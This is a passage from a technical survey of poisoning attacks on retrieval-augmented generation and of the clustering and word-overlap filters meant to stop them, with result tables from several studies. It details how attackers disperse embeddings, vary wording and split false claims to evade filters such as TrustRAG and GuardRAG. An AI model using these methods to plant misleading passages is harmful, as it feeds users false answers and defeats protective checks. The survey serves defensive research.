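| 0.6 | −0.28 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 0.7 | −0.02 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

A larger poison budget leaves less room to spread the passages out, because the bound rises towards *s*² as B grows. Beyond a few passages, however, how close they are to the question matters more than how many there are.

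The bound applies to vectors, but an attacker has to write text. Five passages that support the same false answer may never be as spread out as the geometry allows, so an attacker probably has less room to disperse them than these figures suggest.

The value of *s* also depends on the system. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) points out that random pairs of texts have a nonzero average cosine under some encoders. A cosine of 0.7 may therefore mean a close match under one encoder and a weak one under another.

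Retrievers that rank by the plain dot product weaken the constraint further, because a longer vector can compensate for a wider angle. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) found that with Contriever, a widely used retriever, adversarial passages had much longer vectors than normal ones, which raised their scores. With another retriever, Dragon+, the difference was slight. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023) had earlier proposed limiting the length of passage vectors, which brings the score closer to a cosine. The attacks in these studies optimised passages to rank highly for many questions at once, so they show that vector length can be exploited, but not how much this would help readable poison aimed at one question.

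The bound also limits dispersal under the filter only if *s* comes from the filter's own encoder. In GuardRAG, the filter uses bge-large-en-v1.5, while the default retriever is Contriever. A passage that is close to the question under Contriever is probably close under bge-large-en-v1.5 too, but retrieval doesn't guarantee it.

### Matching the spread of benign passages

Jiao and colleagues report distances, which the relation from the first section converts into cosines. The conversion is approximate because it uses mean distances, so the true mean cosine is equal to the converted value or slightly lower.

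| Passages | Mean distance | Approximate cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Five passages at the bound, *s* = 0.7 | 1.13 | 0.36 |
| Benign, from the 300 questions used to set GuardRAG's cap | 0.877 | 0.62 |
| Benign, in the attack tests | 0.65–0.68 | 0.77–0.79 |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box retriever | 0.49–0.52 | 0.86–0.88 |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box retriever | 0.35–0.38 | 0.93–0.94 |
| POISONCRAFT | 0.22–0.26 | 0.97–0.98 |

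On Natural Questions, the black-box PoisonedRAG passages have a mean distance of 0.376, or a cosine of about 0.93. Jiao and colleagues give two figures for benign passages, and an attacker would need to lower the cosine to 0.62 to match one or to about 0.77 to match the other. Both targets are well above the bound of 0.36.

The question-closeness constraint would matter only if *s* were very high. With five passages, the bound reaches 0.62 when *s* is about 0.83 and 0.77 when *s* is about 0.90. Below those values of *s*, the geometry allows poisoned passages to be as far apart as benign ones.

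Benign passages are subject to the same bound, since the retriever also chose them for their closeness to the question. A poisoned passage needs to score only slightly better than the benign passage it displaces, so it can be farther from the question than other benign passages. A filter therefore can't distinguish the two by their closeness to the question. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) similarly warns that a classifier relying only on embeddings may confuse poisoned documents with relevant clean ones.

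The attacker's main difficulty is that poisoned passages all have to lead the model to the same false answer, even if they differ in wording, style and supporting detail. Benign passages are far apart partly because they cover different things, and some are only loosely related to the question.

### The Schmeichel example with looser passages

GuardRAG depends on a gap between the nearest-neighbour distances of poisoned and benign passages, so poison can escape by closing the gap. The Schmeichel example from the previous section can illustrate the effect on the threshold if its five poisoned distances rise from 0.32–0.36 to 0.62–0.70 and the benign distances stay the same. The new distances are hypothetical and were not measured from actual passages.

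| Content | Nearest-neighbour distance | Gap to the next row |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.611 | 0.002 |
| Identifies the father | 0.612 | 0.008 |
| Poisoned | 0.620 | 0.000 |
| Poisoned | 0.620 | 0.030 |
| Poisoned | 0.650 | 0.030 |
| Poisoned | 0.680 | 0.020 |
| Poisoned | 0.700 | 0.035 |
| Background | 0.735 | 0.065 |
| Background | 0.800 | **0.151** |
| Background | 0.951 | |

The largest gap now lies between two irrelevant background passages. The threshold would be (0.799958 + 0.950748)/2, or about 0.875, which is above the cap of 0.702. GuardRAG therefore sets the threshold to zero and removes nothing, so the model receives all five poisoned passages.

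The benign distances on either side of the poisoned values, 0.612 and 0.735, are only 0.123 apart, so no arrangement of poison between them could produce a gap larger than 0.151.

Removing the cap wouldn't solve the problem. At a threshold of 0.875, every passage except the most isolated one has a neighbour within range. The clusters could then mix poisoned passages with the one containing the correct answer, and GuardRAG might remove both.

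In this example, the poisoned passages could also escape without being as spread out as the benign ones. If all five poisoned distances were just above 0.46, the gap between them and the nearest benign passage would be smaller than 0.151. A distance of 0.46 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.89, which is not far from the average for white-box PoisonedRAG.

However, this outcome requires a benign passage that is unusually far from the others, and many questions may not have one. When Jiao and colleagues ran GuardRAG without any poison, the average threshold was 0.675. No threshold can exceed the cap, so if that average includes the zeros, GuardRAG set the threshold to zero for at most about 4% of questions. GuardRAG would then usually apply a threshold a little below 0.70 to dispersed poison. Some of the poison might still form a cluster at that distance, but benign passages could easily join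 the same cluster.

### What a looser threshold costs

A filter can catch poison at distances of 0.62 to 0.70 only if its threshold is at least that high. Jiao and colleagues tested three fixed thresholds in place of GuardRAG's adaptive one, with five poisoned passages among the ten retrieved. Each cell gives the poison filtering rate, then the clean filtering rate.

| Threshold | HotpotQA | NQ | MS MARCO |
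|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 54%, 0% | 48%, 0% | 18%, 7% |
| 0.5 | 67%, 2% | 64%, 0% | 63%, 11% |
| 0.6 | 89%, 12% | 85%, 8% | 83%, 24% |
| Adaptive | 100%, 3% | 100%, 6% | 95%, 10% |

Raising the fixed threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 removes more of the poison on every dataset, but it also removes more benign passages. On MS MARCO, the loosest setting removes nearly a quarter of the benign passages and still misses 17% of the poison.

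Even a threshold of 0.6 is too low to group the passages in the reworked example. Average-linkage clustering starts by joining single pairs, so a passage whose nearest neighbour is 0.62 away can't join anything at that threshold. A fixed threshold would have to be higher, which would probably make the clean filtering rate worse than in the table.

The adaptive threshold does better than a fixed one because it can be strict for one question and loose for another. In the tests above, it removed more poison than any fixed threshold and fewer benign passages than the loosest one. But the poison in those tests formed tight groups, and the adaptive threshold's advantage comes from a gap between poisoned and benign passages that closes when the poison is spread out.

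Changing the clustering algorithm doesn't avoid the trade-off either. DBSCAN's clean filtering rate of 48% on MS MARCO may be due to its adding a passage to a cluster when the passage is close to a single member in a dense area, even if it is far from the rest. Chains of loosely related benign passages can then join together. Of the other algorithms Jiao and colleagues tried, Affinity Propagation also removed many benign passages, while Mean Shift removed fewer of the poisoned ones.

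### Correct passages that agree with each other

A loose threshold is a problem because true statements of the same fact also resemble one another. Jiao and colleagues tested this by adding copies or paraphrases of correct passages to retrieval results that contained no poison.

| Retrieved passages | Accuracy | Clean filtering rate | Removed as near-duplicates, per question | Removed by clustering, per question |
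|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 11.4% | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| With near-identical copies | 90% | 27.2% | 2.22 | 0.50 |
| With paraphrases | 72% | 35.6% | 0.00 | 3.56 |

The copies did no harm because GuardRAG drops near-duplicates before clustering. The paraphrases differed enough to pass that step but were similar enough to form clusters. As a result, GuardRAG removed more than three of the ten passages per question, and accuracy fell by 18 percentage points even without an attacker.

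The average threshold was almost the same in all three cases, ranging from 0.675 to 0.681, so the additional removals came from how the passages resembled one another, not from a looser threshold. A collection that covers important facts in several independent articles could have the same problem, even though plentiful correct evidence otherwise makes poisoning harder.

One of Jiao and colleagues' cases shows the same thing happening during an attack. The question asks which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in. The correct answer is Lehigh County, and the target answer is Montgomery County. GuardRAG retrieved five poisoned passages, four that give the correct county, and a page of apartment listings. Their nearest-neighbour distances, in order, are:

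| Content | Nearest-neighbour distance | Gap to the next row |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.311 | 0.000 |
| Correct answer | 0.311 | 0.037 |
| Poisoned | 0.348 | 0.000 |
| Poisoned | 0.348 | 0.013 |
| Poisoned | 0.361 | 0.000 |
| Poisoned | 0.361 | 0.052 |
| Poisoned | 0.413 | 0.120 |
| Correct answer | 0.533 | 0.039 |
| Correct answer | 0.572 | **0.250** |
| Apartment listings | 0.822 | |

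The two passages closest to each other are both correct and use nearly the same words to describe Macungie as the second-oldest borough in Lehigh County. The largest gap separates the apartment listings from everything else, so the threshold is (0.572151 + 0.821804)/2, or 0.697. At that distance, the other nine passages form one cluster, and GuardRAG removes all of them, so only the apartment listings reach the model.

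The model still answered "Lehigh County", presumably from what it had learned in training. The case therefore counts as a success for the filter on both attack success rate and accuracy, even though the filter removed all the evidence for the answer. If the question had been about a private document or a recent event, the model would have had no knowledge from training to use instead.

The number of passages the model receives, from one to ten, depends here on how far an irrelevant page, the apartment listings, is from its nearest neighbour. The threshold was only 0.005 below the cap. If the listings had been about 0.01 farther from their nearest neighbour, the threshold would have exceeded the cap and GuardRAG would have removed nothing. If their distance had been less than about 0.69, the largest gap would have been between 0.413 and 0.533. The threshold would then have been 0.473, which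 might have separated the poison from most of the correct passages.

### The same trade-off in other filters

GuardRAG isn't the only filter that loses clean passages by removing passages that agree. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* applied a reimplementation of TrustRAG's first stage to four text collections, using the same fixed thresholds throughout, and reports that it missed less than 1% of the poison in each. The share of clean passages it removed varied much more, from 1.4% for medical texts to about 15% for both NQ and legal contracts and 66.5% for financial documents. Repetitive wording in financial documents may explain the last figure. The test used only 40 questions per collection, but the differences are so large that a threshold chosen on one collection can't be trusted on another.

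RAGDefender's results also depend on the test. Kim and colleagues report that it missed 3% of poisoned passages and removed no benign ones. They attribute the misses to poisoned passages that closely resemble genuine ones. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* ran the released code on PoisonedRAG's NQ passages, without the repeated question and with a smaller encoder than Kim and colleagues used. Given the five highest-ranked passages, RAGDefender removed 60% of the poisoned passages and 25% of the benign ones. Given five poisoned and five benign passages, it removed 83% of the poisoned passages and 7% of the benign ones.

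Li, Guo and Xu (2026), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, measured the trade-off most directly. Their filter, CoordGuard, looks for passages that are close both to one another and to the question. For each pair of retrieved passages, it multiplies their similarity by the smaller of their similarities to the question:

$$W_{ij} = \cos(p_i,p_j)\,\cdot\,\min\{\cos(q,p_i),\,\cos(q,p_j)\}.$$

CoordGuard links the pairs whose values are unusually high for that question. It then scores each linked group by how similar its members are to one another, how close they are to the question, and how many there are. One mode always removes the highest-scoring group, while the other removes it only if its score exceeds a threshold, which Li and colleagues set using retrieval results without poison.

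The tests used 1,000 NQ questions, three poisoned passages per question, a retrieval depth of five, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the answering model. Li and colleagues calculated ASR only over questions for which the retriever returned at least one poisoned passage. The table shows the results when CoordGuard used Contriever embeddings. A threshold at the 95th percentile, for example, is higher than the scores of 95% of the poison-free questions used to set it.

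| When CoordGuard removes a group | Accuracy without poison | ASR with poison |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 32.8% | 57.6% |
| Above the 95th percentile | 33.0% | 44.4% |
| Above the 90th percentile | 32.4% | 40.5% |
| Above the 80th percentile | 31.5% | 33.1% |
| At the lowest threshold that keeps accuracy above 30% | 30.2% | 26.7% |
| Always | 25.4% | 21.1% |

Moderate thresholds reduce accuracy only slightly but let many attacks succeed. With another encoder, E5, always removing the group lowered ASR further, to 16.7%, but accuracy without poison fell to 19.2%, a loss of more than two fifths of the model's correct answers. At that setting, the filter removed passages on about 90% of the questions that contained no poison.

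Li and colleagues call the cause "benign co-relevance", meaning that correct passages about one fact are also close to one another and to the question. In 80% of the cases where the filter lowered accuracy, the answer came from a single source of evidence, and CoordGuard removed the passages from that source as a group. Near-duplicates accounted for only 1%, so deduplication wouldn't have helped. This agrees with GuardRAG's result on paraphrases. On HotpotQA, where the evidence for an answer is spread over different subjects, always removing the group lowered accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points.

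Fetching replacements for the removed passages recovers some of this loss. On the poison-free questions where CoordGuard had removed a group, accuracy was 21.9% without the filter, 14.5% with it, and 27.9% when the system replaced the removed passages with lower-ranked ones. But Li and colleagues' setup guaranteed that the replacements contained no poison, which a real system can't guarantee.

Other encoders don't separate poisoned questions from clean ones well either. Li and colleagues tested seven and measured the AUC of each, which is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned question scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The AUCs ranged from 0.657 to 0.740, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. With E5, a threshold that left 90% of clean questions alone also left 49% of the poisoned ones alone. Poisoned and benign groups overlapped this much even though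 the attacker had tried only to vary the passages' wording, not to disperse their embeddings.

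## Making the same false claim in varied wording and styles

An attacker can reword a false claim with almost no effort, because a language model can write as many paraphrases as requested. Rewording works well against a filter that compares words but less well against one that compares embeddings, because paraphrases keep the same meaning. Attackers who want to evade both kinds of filter have to vary more than the words, and some now compare the finished passages with one another.

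### Different words, similar embeddings

A common measure of shared vocabulary is the Jaccard score. If *A* and *B* are the sets of words in two texts, the score is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

which is 1 for identical vocabularies and 0 for texts with no words in common. The sentences "John Williams composed the Mission: Impossible theme" and "Mission: Impossible owes its famous opening tune to John Williams" contain 13 different words between them and share four, so they score 0.31. Their ROUGE-L score, which also depends on word order, is 4/17, or 0.24. That is just below TrustRAG's threshold of 0.25, although both sentences make the same claim and an encoder would probably place them close together.

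*A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, a preprint from July 2026, measures this difference on a larger scale. A sybil is one of several false identities controlled by the same person. Here, six poisoned passages per question are meant to look like independent sources, and "polymorphic" means their wording varies. Llama-3.1-8B wrote passages of about 100 words each for questions from NQ and HotpotQA, and Qwen2.5-72B rejected groups in which too many passages supported only the correct answer. Across the 2,982 remaining groups, passages in the same group had an average Jaccard score of 0.32 and a maximum of 0.60.

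For 500 of the questions, the researchers also made groups of near-copies with an average score of 1.00. They tested how many groups of each kind would be flagged by a filter that used either word overlap or the cosine similarity of embeddings from an encoder called E5. The last column shows how often the filter would mistakenly flag a pair of clean passages on the same topic.

| Filter | Near-copies flagged | Varied passages flagged | Clean same-topic pairs flagged |
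|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard score of 0.60 or more | 100% | 0% | – |
| E5 cosine of 0.90 or more | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| E5 cosine of 0.95 or more | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| E5 cosine of 0.99 or more | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The word-overlap filter missed every group of varied passages. Its threshold was as high as the greatest overlap in any group, so a lower threshold would have caught some of them. The benchmark doesn't report a false-positive rate for word overlap, so it is unknown how many more false positives a lower threshold would produce.

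The E5 filter still flagged 85.8% of the varied groups at a threshold of 0.95, so changing most of the words moved the embeddings only a little. This fits what Jiao and colleagues found earlier, that paraphrases of correct passages still form clusters.

The E5 filter's false-positive rates look low partly because they are calculated per pair of passages, and ten retrieved passages form 45 pairs. If each pair independently had a 1.8% chance of reaching the threshold, about 56% of poison-free retrievals would contain at least one such pair (1 − 0.982⁴⁵). At a threshold of 0.90, nearly all would. This rough calculation probably overstates the problem, because the pairs aren't independent and retrieved passages don't always share a topic. A filter can also ignore isolated pairs, as GuardRAG does. The benchmark didn't test any of the four published clustering filters.

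### How varied wording affects the answering model

Varied wording can also make the model more likely to give the target answer. To test this separately from retrieval and filtering, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-72B a fixed set of ten passages for each of the 500 questions. Six were poisoned, two supported the correct answer and two were filler.

| Model's response | With near-copies | With varied passages |
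|---|---|---|
| Target answer | 4.0% | 22.8% |
| Correct answer | 16.4% | 19.2% |
| No answer | 38.2% | 30.8% |
| Another wrong answer | 41.4% | 27.2% |

The model answered correctly even less often with the near-copies than with the varied passages, but the near-copies mostly led it to give no answer or a wrong answer other than the target. The varied passages produced the target answer 18.8 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval 15.4 to 22.4 points). One possible reason is that differently worded passages look like independent evidence, although the experiment didn't test this.

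This gap is measured against near-copies, which are an extreme baseline. Varied wording would probably add less to an attack such as PoisonedRAG, whose passages already differ somewhat. The comparison also used only one answering model and one mixture of passages.

The complete benchmark covers five models. With the same mixture of ten passages, they gave the target answer for 16% (Qwen2.5-7B) to 22% (GPT-4o-mini) of questions. When the system retrieved the passages itself, about four of the six poisoned ones reached the top ten, and the models gave the target answer for 15% to 22% of questions. Without poisoned passages, the rate was about 1%.

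These rates are much lower than PoisonedRAG's, partly because the tests differ. The prompt showed the models that "Unknown" was an acceptable answer, and the scoring required an exact match with the target answer or one of its listed variants. The poison also varied in quality. The researchers read 100 of the groups, and only 76 met their strictest standard for supporting the target answer. The average rate across the five models was 3.6 points higher on those 76.

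### Divide and Doubt: varying the set as a whole

Divide and Doubt (DND), an attack published by Chen and colleagues in September 2026, varies both the passages' document style, such as a news report or an encyclopaedia entry, and the context or reasoning that leads to the false answer. These differences are intended to spread the passages' embeddings further apart than paraphrasing would.

Too much variation could weaken the false claim or make the passages contradict one another. A second language model therefore checks that each passage still leads to the target answer on its own and that the set is consistent. The attack also limits the maximum and average word overlap between passages, measured with ROUGE-L, the same score that TrustRAG uses.

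With a budget of five passages, four support the target answer directly. The fifth casts doubt on the evidence for the correct answer, then supports the false one. It is meant for cases where the retriever also returns correct evidence, which another direct statement of the false claim would not challenge. The fifth passage never states the correct answer, because a response that repeated it would count as a failed attack under strict ASR. It contains no instructions to the model, so it isn't a prompt injection.

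The attack then adds text to each passage to help the retriever find it. In the black-box version, this text varies from passage to passage, so it doesn't pull the embeddings together as a repeated question would. The white-box version uses the retriever's internals to compute the text. Neither version gets feedback from the filter or the answering model.

Chen and colleagues used Contriever, the retriever in their main tests, to measure how dispersed the resulting passages were. The table gives the mean cosine similarity among the five poisoned passages for a question. GPT-5-mini wrote the passages for both attacks.

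| Dataset | Access to the retriever | PoisonedRAG | DND |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Black-box | 0.897 | 0.709 |
| | White-box | 0.703 | 0.661 |
| NQ | Black-box | 0.846 | 0.634 |
| | White-box | 0.656 | 0.608 |

On HotpotQA with black-box access, the mean cosine similarity between an attack's passages is 0.897 for PoisonedRAG and 0.709 for DND, which corresponds to an increase in distance from about 0.45 to 0.76. Most of this added spread comes from the passages' main text. DND's mean was already 0.142 lower than PoisonedRAG's before either attack added its retrieval text, and it was 0.188 lower in the finished passages.

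DND's passages may not be as spread out as they could be. The bound in the previous section implies that five passages with an average cosine of about 0.88 with the question can't have a mean cosine with each other below 0.709. If DND's passages are less similar to the question than that, they could be spread out further. Chen and colleagues don't report the passages' similarity to the question.

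They also don't report how similar the benign passages are to one another under Contriever, so it isn't clear whether DND's passages are as dispersed as benign ones. TrustRAG's filter normally uses SimCSE embeddings, which may place the passages closer together or farther apart than Contriever's do.

### Results against TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG

Chen and colleagues tested both attacks on 100 questions from each dataset, with five poisoned passages per question and a retrieval depth of five. The answering models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Each cell gives the average strict ASR over the three models, first for PoisonedRAG and then for DND.

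| Dataset | Access to the retriever | No defence | TrustRAG | SeCon-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Black-box | 90.0%, 90.7% | 2.3%, 29.0% | 2.3%, 26.3% |
| | White-box | 90.3%, 91.0% | 2.3%, 36.3% | 2.7%, 38.0% |
| NQ | Black-box | 89.7%, 87.7% | 4.0%, 18.3% | 3.7%, 18.7% |
| | White-box | 95.0%, 93.3% | 3.3%, 26.7% | 6.0%, 27.3% |

Without a defence, DND was no more effective than PoisonedRAG. Against both TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG, it succeeded more often than PoisonedRAG for every model, dataset and type of access. Its success rate against these defences ranged from 14%, for Llama on NQ with TrustRAG, to 47%, for Qwen on HotpotQA with SeCon-RAG. Each test used 100 questions, so a rate near 29% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. DND's advantage over PoisonedRAG is much too large to be chance, but small differences between tests may not be meaningful.

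The defences still prevented most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The clustering filter accounts for only part of this, because both systems also check the remaining passages for conflicting evidence.

The results for TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG are also not independent, because both start with the same filter in Chen and colleagues' implementations, which combines K-means with a word-overlap test. The published version of SeCon-RAG instead clusters the whole text collection before retrieval, so the results don't show whether DND would get past that step.

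The filter also used a cosine threshold of 0.88 instead of TrustRAG's usual 0.85. The change made little difference against PoisonedRAG, but it could matter more for passages whose similarity is close to the threshold.

DND was less successful on NQ than on HotpotQA, even though its passages were more dispersed on NQ. This may be partly because fewer of its passages were retrieved on NQ. In a separate black-box test with Contriever, 98% of DND's passages reached the top five on HotpotQA, compared with about 73% on NQ, a figure inferred from the combined average. More benign passages therefore reached the filter and the later checks on NQ. On HotpotQA, almost every retrieved passage was poisoned, so K-means had hardly any benign passages to separate from the poisoned ones.

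The black-box version's results also depend on the system's retriever. The next table shows them for the same poisoned passages with three retrievers, averaged over both datasets and all three models.

| Retriever | Poisoned passages retrieved | ASR with no defence | ASR with TrustRAG | ASR with SeCon-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 85.9% | 85.5% | 23.7% | 22.3% |
| ANCE | 81.1% | 84.5% | 21.5% | 22.5% |
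| DPR | 42.6% | 61.8% | 13.0% | 14.3% |

The attack worked about as well with ANCE as with Contriever. With DPR, fewer than half of the poisoned passages were in the top five, and the attack succeeded less often, with or without the defences.

DND did much better than PoisonedRAG against another filter, RAGuard, but not against RAGDefender, which stopped few attacks of either kind in these tests.

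### Variation without checks across the set

An attacker can also produce varied passages without comparing them to one another. *CPA-RAG* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses several language models and prompts to write and revise the poisoned passages. The attack checks that each passage is close enough to the question and leads to the target answer, but it doesn't limit how similar the passages in a set can be to one another.

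The passages vary more than PoisonedRAG's. They scored 0.33 on a measure of repetition, compared with 0.63 for black-box PoisonedRAG and 0.16 for natural text. Using several writing models also made the attack more effective against GPT-4o. With no defence, it succeeded on 92% of NQ questions, compared with 51% to 62% when a single model wrote all the passages. Other answering models were about as easy to mislead whether one model or several wrote the passages.

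Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the attack against paraphrasing, perplexity filtering (which looks for unnatural text), duplicate removal and retrieving more passages, but not against a clustering filter. Chen and colleagues later ran it against TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG. On HotpotQA, its success rate fell from about 90% without a defence to 3–10%, depending on the model and the defence. On NQ, it fell to 3–7%.

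Even these few successes may not come from poison that escaped the filter. Chen and colleagues also tested an older attack that optimises passages only for retrieval. It produced the target answer for 2% to 8% of HotpotQA questions without a defence, and for 4% to 11% with TrustRAG. The models therefore seem to give some target answers by mistake even when the poison has little effect, so CPA-RAG's actual effect may be close to zero.

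In a similar test, Zhou and colleagues, who designed TrustRAG, prompted a model to vary the meaning, logic and style of PoisonedRAG's passages. They then tested the rewritten passages on NQ with both stages of TrustRAG and Mistral-Nemo-12B.

| Poisoned passages planted | Original passages, without the question | Varied passages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 5% |
| 3 | 2% | 5% |
| 4 | 2% | 9% |
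| 5 | 1% | 8% |

Variation raised the success rate by only a few percentage points when the attacker planted two or more passages. It lowered the rate when the attacker planted just one, so the rewriting may have made individual passages less convincing. DND's black-box success rate against TrustRAG on NQ was 18%, measured with a different model, Mistral-7B. The studies also used different questions and writing models, so the gap can't be attributed to DND's checks alone.

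### Whether word overlap or clustering fails first

DND changes both the embeddings and the wording that TrustRAG's filter tests, so we can't tell from its overall success rate which test it defeats. The best evidence comes from an ablation by Chen and colleagues, who built new sets of passages with and without the limits on word overlap. They tested these on Qwen2.5-7B and averaged the results over both datasets and both kinds of access to the retriever. Survival is the share of retrieved poisoned passages that the shared filter keeps. Defended ASR is the attack success rate averaged over TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG.

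| Limits on word overlap | Survival | Defended ASR | ASR with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar pair and average | 90.5% | 43.6% | 93.0% |
| Most similar pair only | 90.3% | 43.8% | 93.0% |
| Average only | 81.0% | 40.9% | 93.2% |
| None | 42.9% | 26.5% | 94.8% |

Without the limits, the filter removed more than half of the poisoned passages, even though they still differed in style and lines of support. The attack success rate with no defence hardly changed, so the limits help the passages get through the filter without making them more persuasive. Limiting only the most similar pair worked as well as using both limits, which suggests that a single pair with similar wording can be enough to expose a group.

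The choice of similarity measure also mattered. Chen and colleagues replaced ROUGE-L with three alternatives:

| Measure used to limit similarity | Survival | Defended ASR |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 90.5% | 43.6% |
| SimCSE embeddings | 84.9% | 40.8% |
| Character-based TF-IDF | 73.5% | 36.9% |
| Jaccard score | 64.9% | 38.0% |

ROUGE-L worked best, probably because the filter uses the same measure. Some of the difference could instead come from how strict each limit was, since the same value can be stricter on one measure than on another.

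Dispersing passages under Contriever isn't enough to get past the filter. On HotpotQA, white-box PoisonedRAG's passages had a mean cosine of 0.703 under Contriever, almost the same as the 0.709 of black-box DND. But against TrustRAG, PoisonedRAG had an ASR of 2.3% and DND had 29.0%. PoisonedRAG doesn't limit word overlap, which may be why the filter caught its passages, but they may also be closer together under the filter's own encoder.

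These results suggest that the word-overlap test fails first. The sybil benchmark fits this explanation, since its varied passages got past a word-overlap filter much more easily than an embedding filter. But no published test has run DND against TrustRAG's clustering with the word-overlap test switched off, so it isn't clear how well the clustering would work alone.

Word overlap also doesn't account for all of DND's success. Even without the limits, its defended ASR was 26.5%, while PoisonedRAG averaged 3.4% with the same model, datasets and defences in the main tests. Differences in style and reasoning probably explain part of this gap, although they change the wording and so may also lower word overlap.

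The passage that casts doubt on the correct answer also makes the attack more effective. Replacing it with another direct statement of the false claim lowered ASR by 6 to 7 percentage points, averaged over both datasets, all three models and nine RAG configurations, most of which don't use clustering. Three passages that included a doubting one had a slightly higher ASR (58.8%) than five that all supported the target answer directly (57.4%). Chen and colleagues don't report this effect separately for TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG.

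The size of these effects is uncertain because results vary between sets of passages. Under the conditions of the word-overlap ablation, the complete attack had an average ASR of about 33% in the main tests but 43.6% with the newly built passages. Because ASR differed by about ten points with no intended change in the attack, the 17-point drop in ASR from removing the limits is less certain. The 48-point drop in survival is stronger evidence that the limits matter.

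Removing the word-overlap test from TrustRAG would make it harder for varied poisoned passages to get past the filter, but Zhou and colleagues found that the filter then discards many benign passages. Without the test, it always removes whichever of its two groups has passages that are more alike. On poison-free NQ questions, the share of benign passages it kept fell from 85% to 53%, and on HotpotQA the share fell from 82% to 49%. The change also wouldn't stop every attack, because if all five retrieved passages are poisoned, the model still reads the group that remains.

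## Splitting the false claim or hiding it in ordinary text

Chen and colleagues varied the style and reasoning of their passages, but each passage still led to the target answer on its own. Other attackers avoid restating the whole claim by dividing the support for it among several weak passages, mixing false text with ordinary text, or placing poisoned items in the middle of benign ones.

### Weak support spread over five passages

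In *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026) plant five passages per question, none of which mentions the correct answer. Each is a neutral reference paragraph, and about four fifths of it is ordinary text on the subject. The rest supports the target answer in a different way in each passage. One gives selected background details that make the answer plausible, another links the question to associated ideas, a third blurs the difference between the right and wrong answers, and a fourth presents the false claim as background knowledge. The fifth supports the answer most explicitly, in a short neutral statement.

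The tests used 100 matched pairs of questions from HotpotQA and MS MARCO and covered 108 system configurations. The retriever ranked passages by shared words (BM25), embeddings (BGE) or links between documents (graph retrieval), and returned two, three or five of them. The system searched one poisoned database, a poisoned and a clean copy of the same database, or two poisoned copies. Llama 4 Scout or gpt-oss-120b wrote the answers. Pereira and colleagues used regression to estimate the average effect of each setting on ASR, with the others held fixed.

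| Change to the system | Average change in ASR, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Add a clean second database | −8.4 |
| Add a poisoned second database | +2.6 |
| Retrieve five passages instead of two | +7.6 |
| Use graph retrieval instead of BM25 | −6.4 |
| Use gpt-oss-120b instead of Llama 4 Scout | +8.8 |

The attack thus works best when the system retrieves more passages and the attacker can reach every source. It is less effective when clean passages from a second source compete for the few retrieval slots. Embedding-based retrieval generally gave some protection, but much less on MS MARCO when the system retrieved five passages.

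Pereira and colleagues attribute the effect of retrieval depth to weak signals accumulating. However, retrieving more passages also raises the chance that the most explicit one reaches the model. The regression can't separate these explanations, and they didn't test the five passages individually.

They didn't test a clustering filter either, and leave checks across documents to future work. Their evidence of stealth comes from a score they designed to measure how openly a single document supports the false claim. Most of the attack's text scored as normal, while an earlier, more direct attack scored as poisoned much more often. The score gives the most weight to explicit mentions of the target answer, which this attack mostly avoids. It also requires the target answer as an input, which a real defender wouldn't know.

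After the claim is split, an encoder could still place the five passages close together, because they all contain the question's main terms and most of their text covers the same subject. RAGDefender might also find them, because it counts passages that share important keywords.

### A conclusion that needs two passages

*InceptionRAG* divides the false claim into two statements that imply the target answer only when the model combines them. In the paper's example, the question is which country won the 2018 World Cup. One passage contains the claim that Argentina won the 2016 Olympic Games, and the other the claim that the same country won both competitions. Neither passage links Argentina directly to the World Cup. The attack also adds text that repeats the question and makes the false statements look authoritative.

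On NQ, this attack had an ASR of 72.3% against a defence that looks for passages with an unusual influence on the model's attention. Earlier attacks reached at most 16.7%. Larger answering models were more vulnerable, probably because they are better at drawing the inference.

That defence examines passages individually, so the result is little evidence about clustering. A pair on its own would escape GuardRAG, which removes only clusters with at least three members. TrustRAG has no such minimum, and its first stage stopped nearly all PoisonedRAG attacks that used two passages. Both InceptionRAG passages repeat the question, which probably brings their embeddings closer together. If a filter removes either passage, the other does not imply the target answer on its own.

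### How CamoDocs changes the embeddings

CamoDocs, the attack by Jung and colleagues, joins false text to ordinary text in the same passage. A language model writes benign and false drafts for the question. The attack cuts the drafts into pieces and pairs each false piece with a benign one. It then replaces some words in the benign pieces to push the passages' embeddings apart, leaving the false pieces unchanged. Because the attacker has only black-box access to the retriever, the attack uses a different, public encoder to measure how far apart the embeddings are.

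An embedding summarises the whole passage, so changing the benign half moves the vector even when the false half stays the same. Jung and colleagues added the parts of the attack one at a time and tested each version against TrustRAG on HotpotQA, with Llama-3.1-8B.

| Version of the attack | ASR |
|---|---|
| False text only | 8.7% |
| With benign text added | 10.4% |
| With both texts cut into pieces first | 11.5% |
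| With words replaced to spread the embeddings | 28.7% |
| With a readability check on the replacements | 29.1% |

Ordinary text alone does little to hide the false claim. Most of the improvement comes from replacing words, and the choice of words matters, since random replacements gave an attack success rate of only 16.3%.

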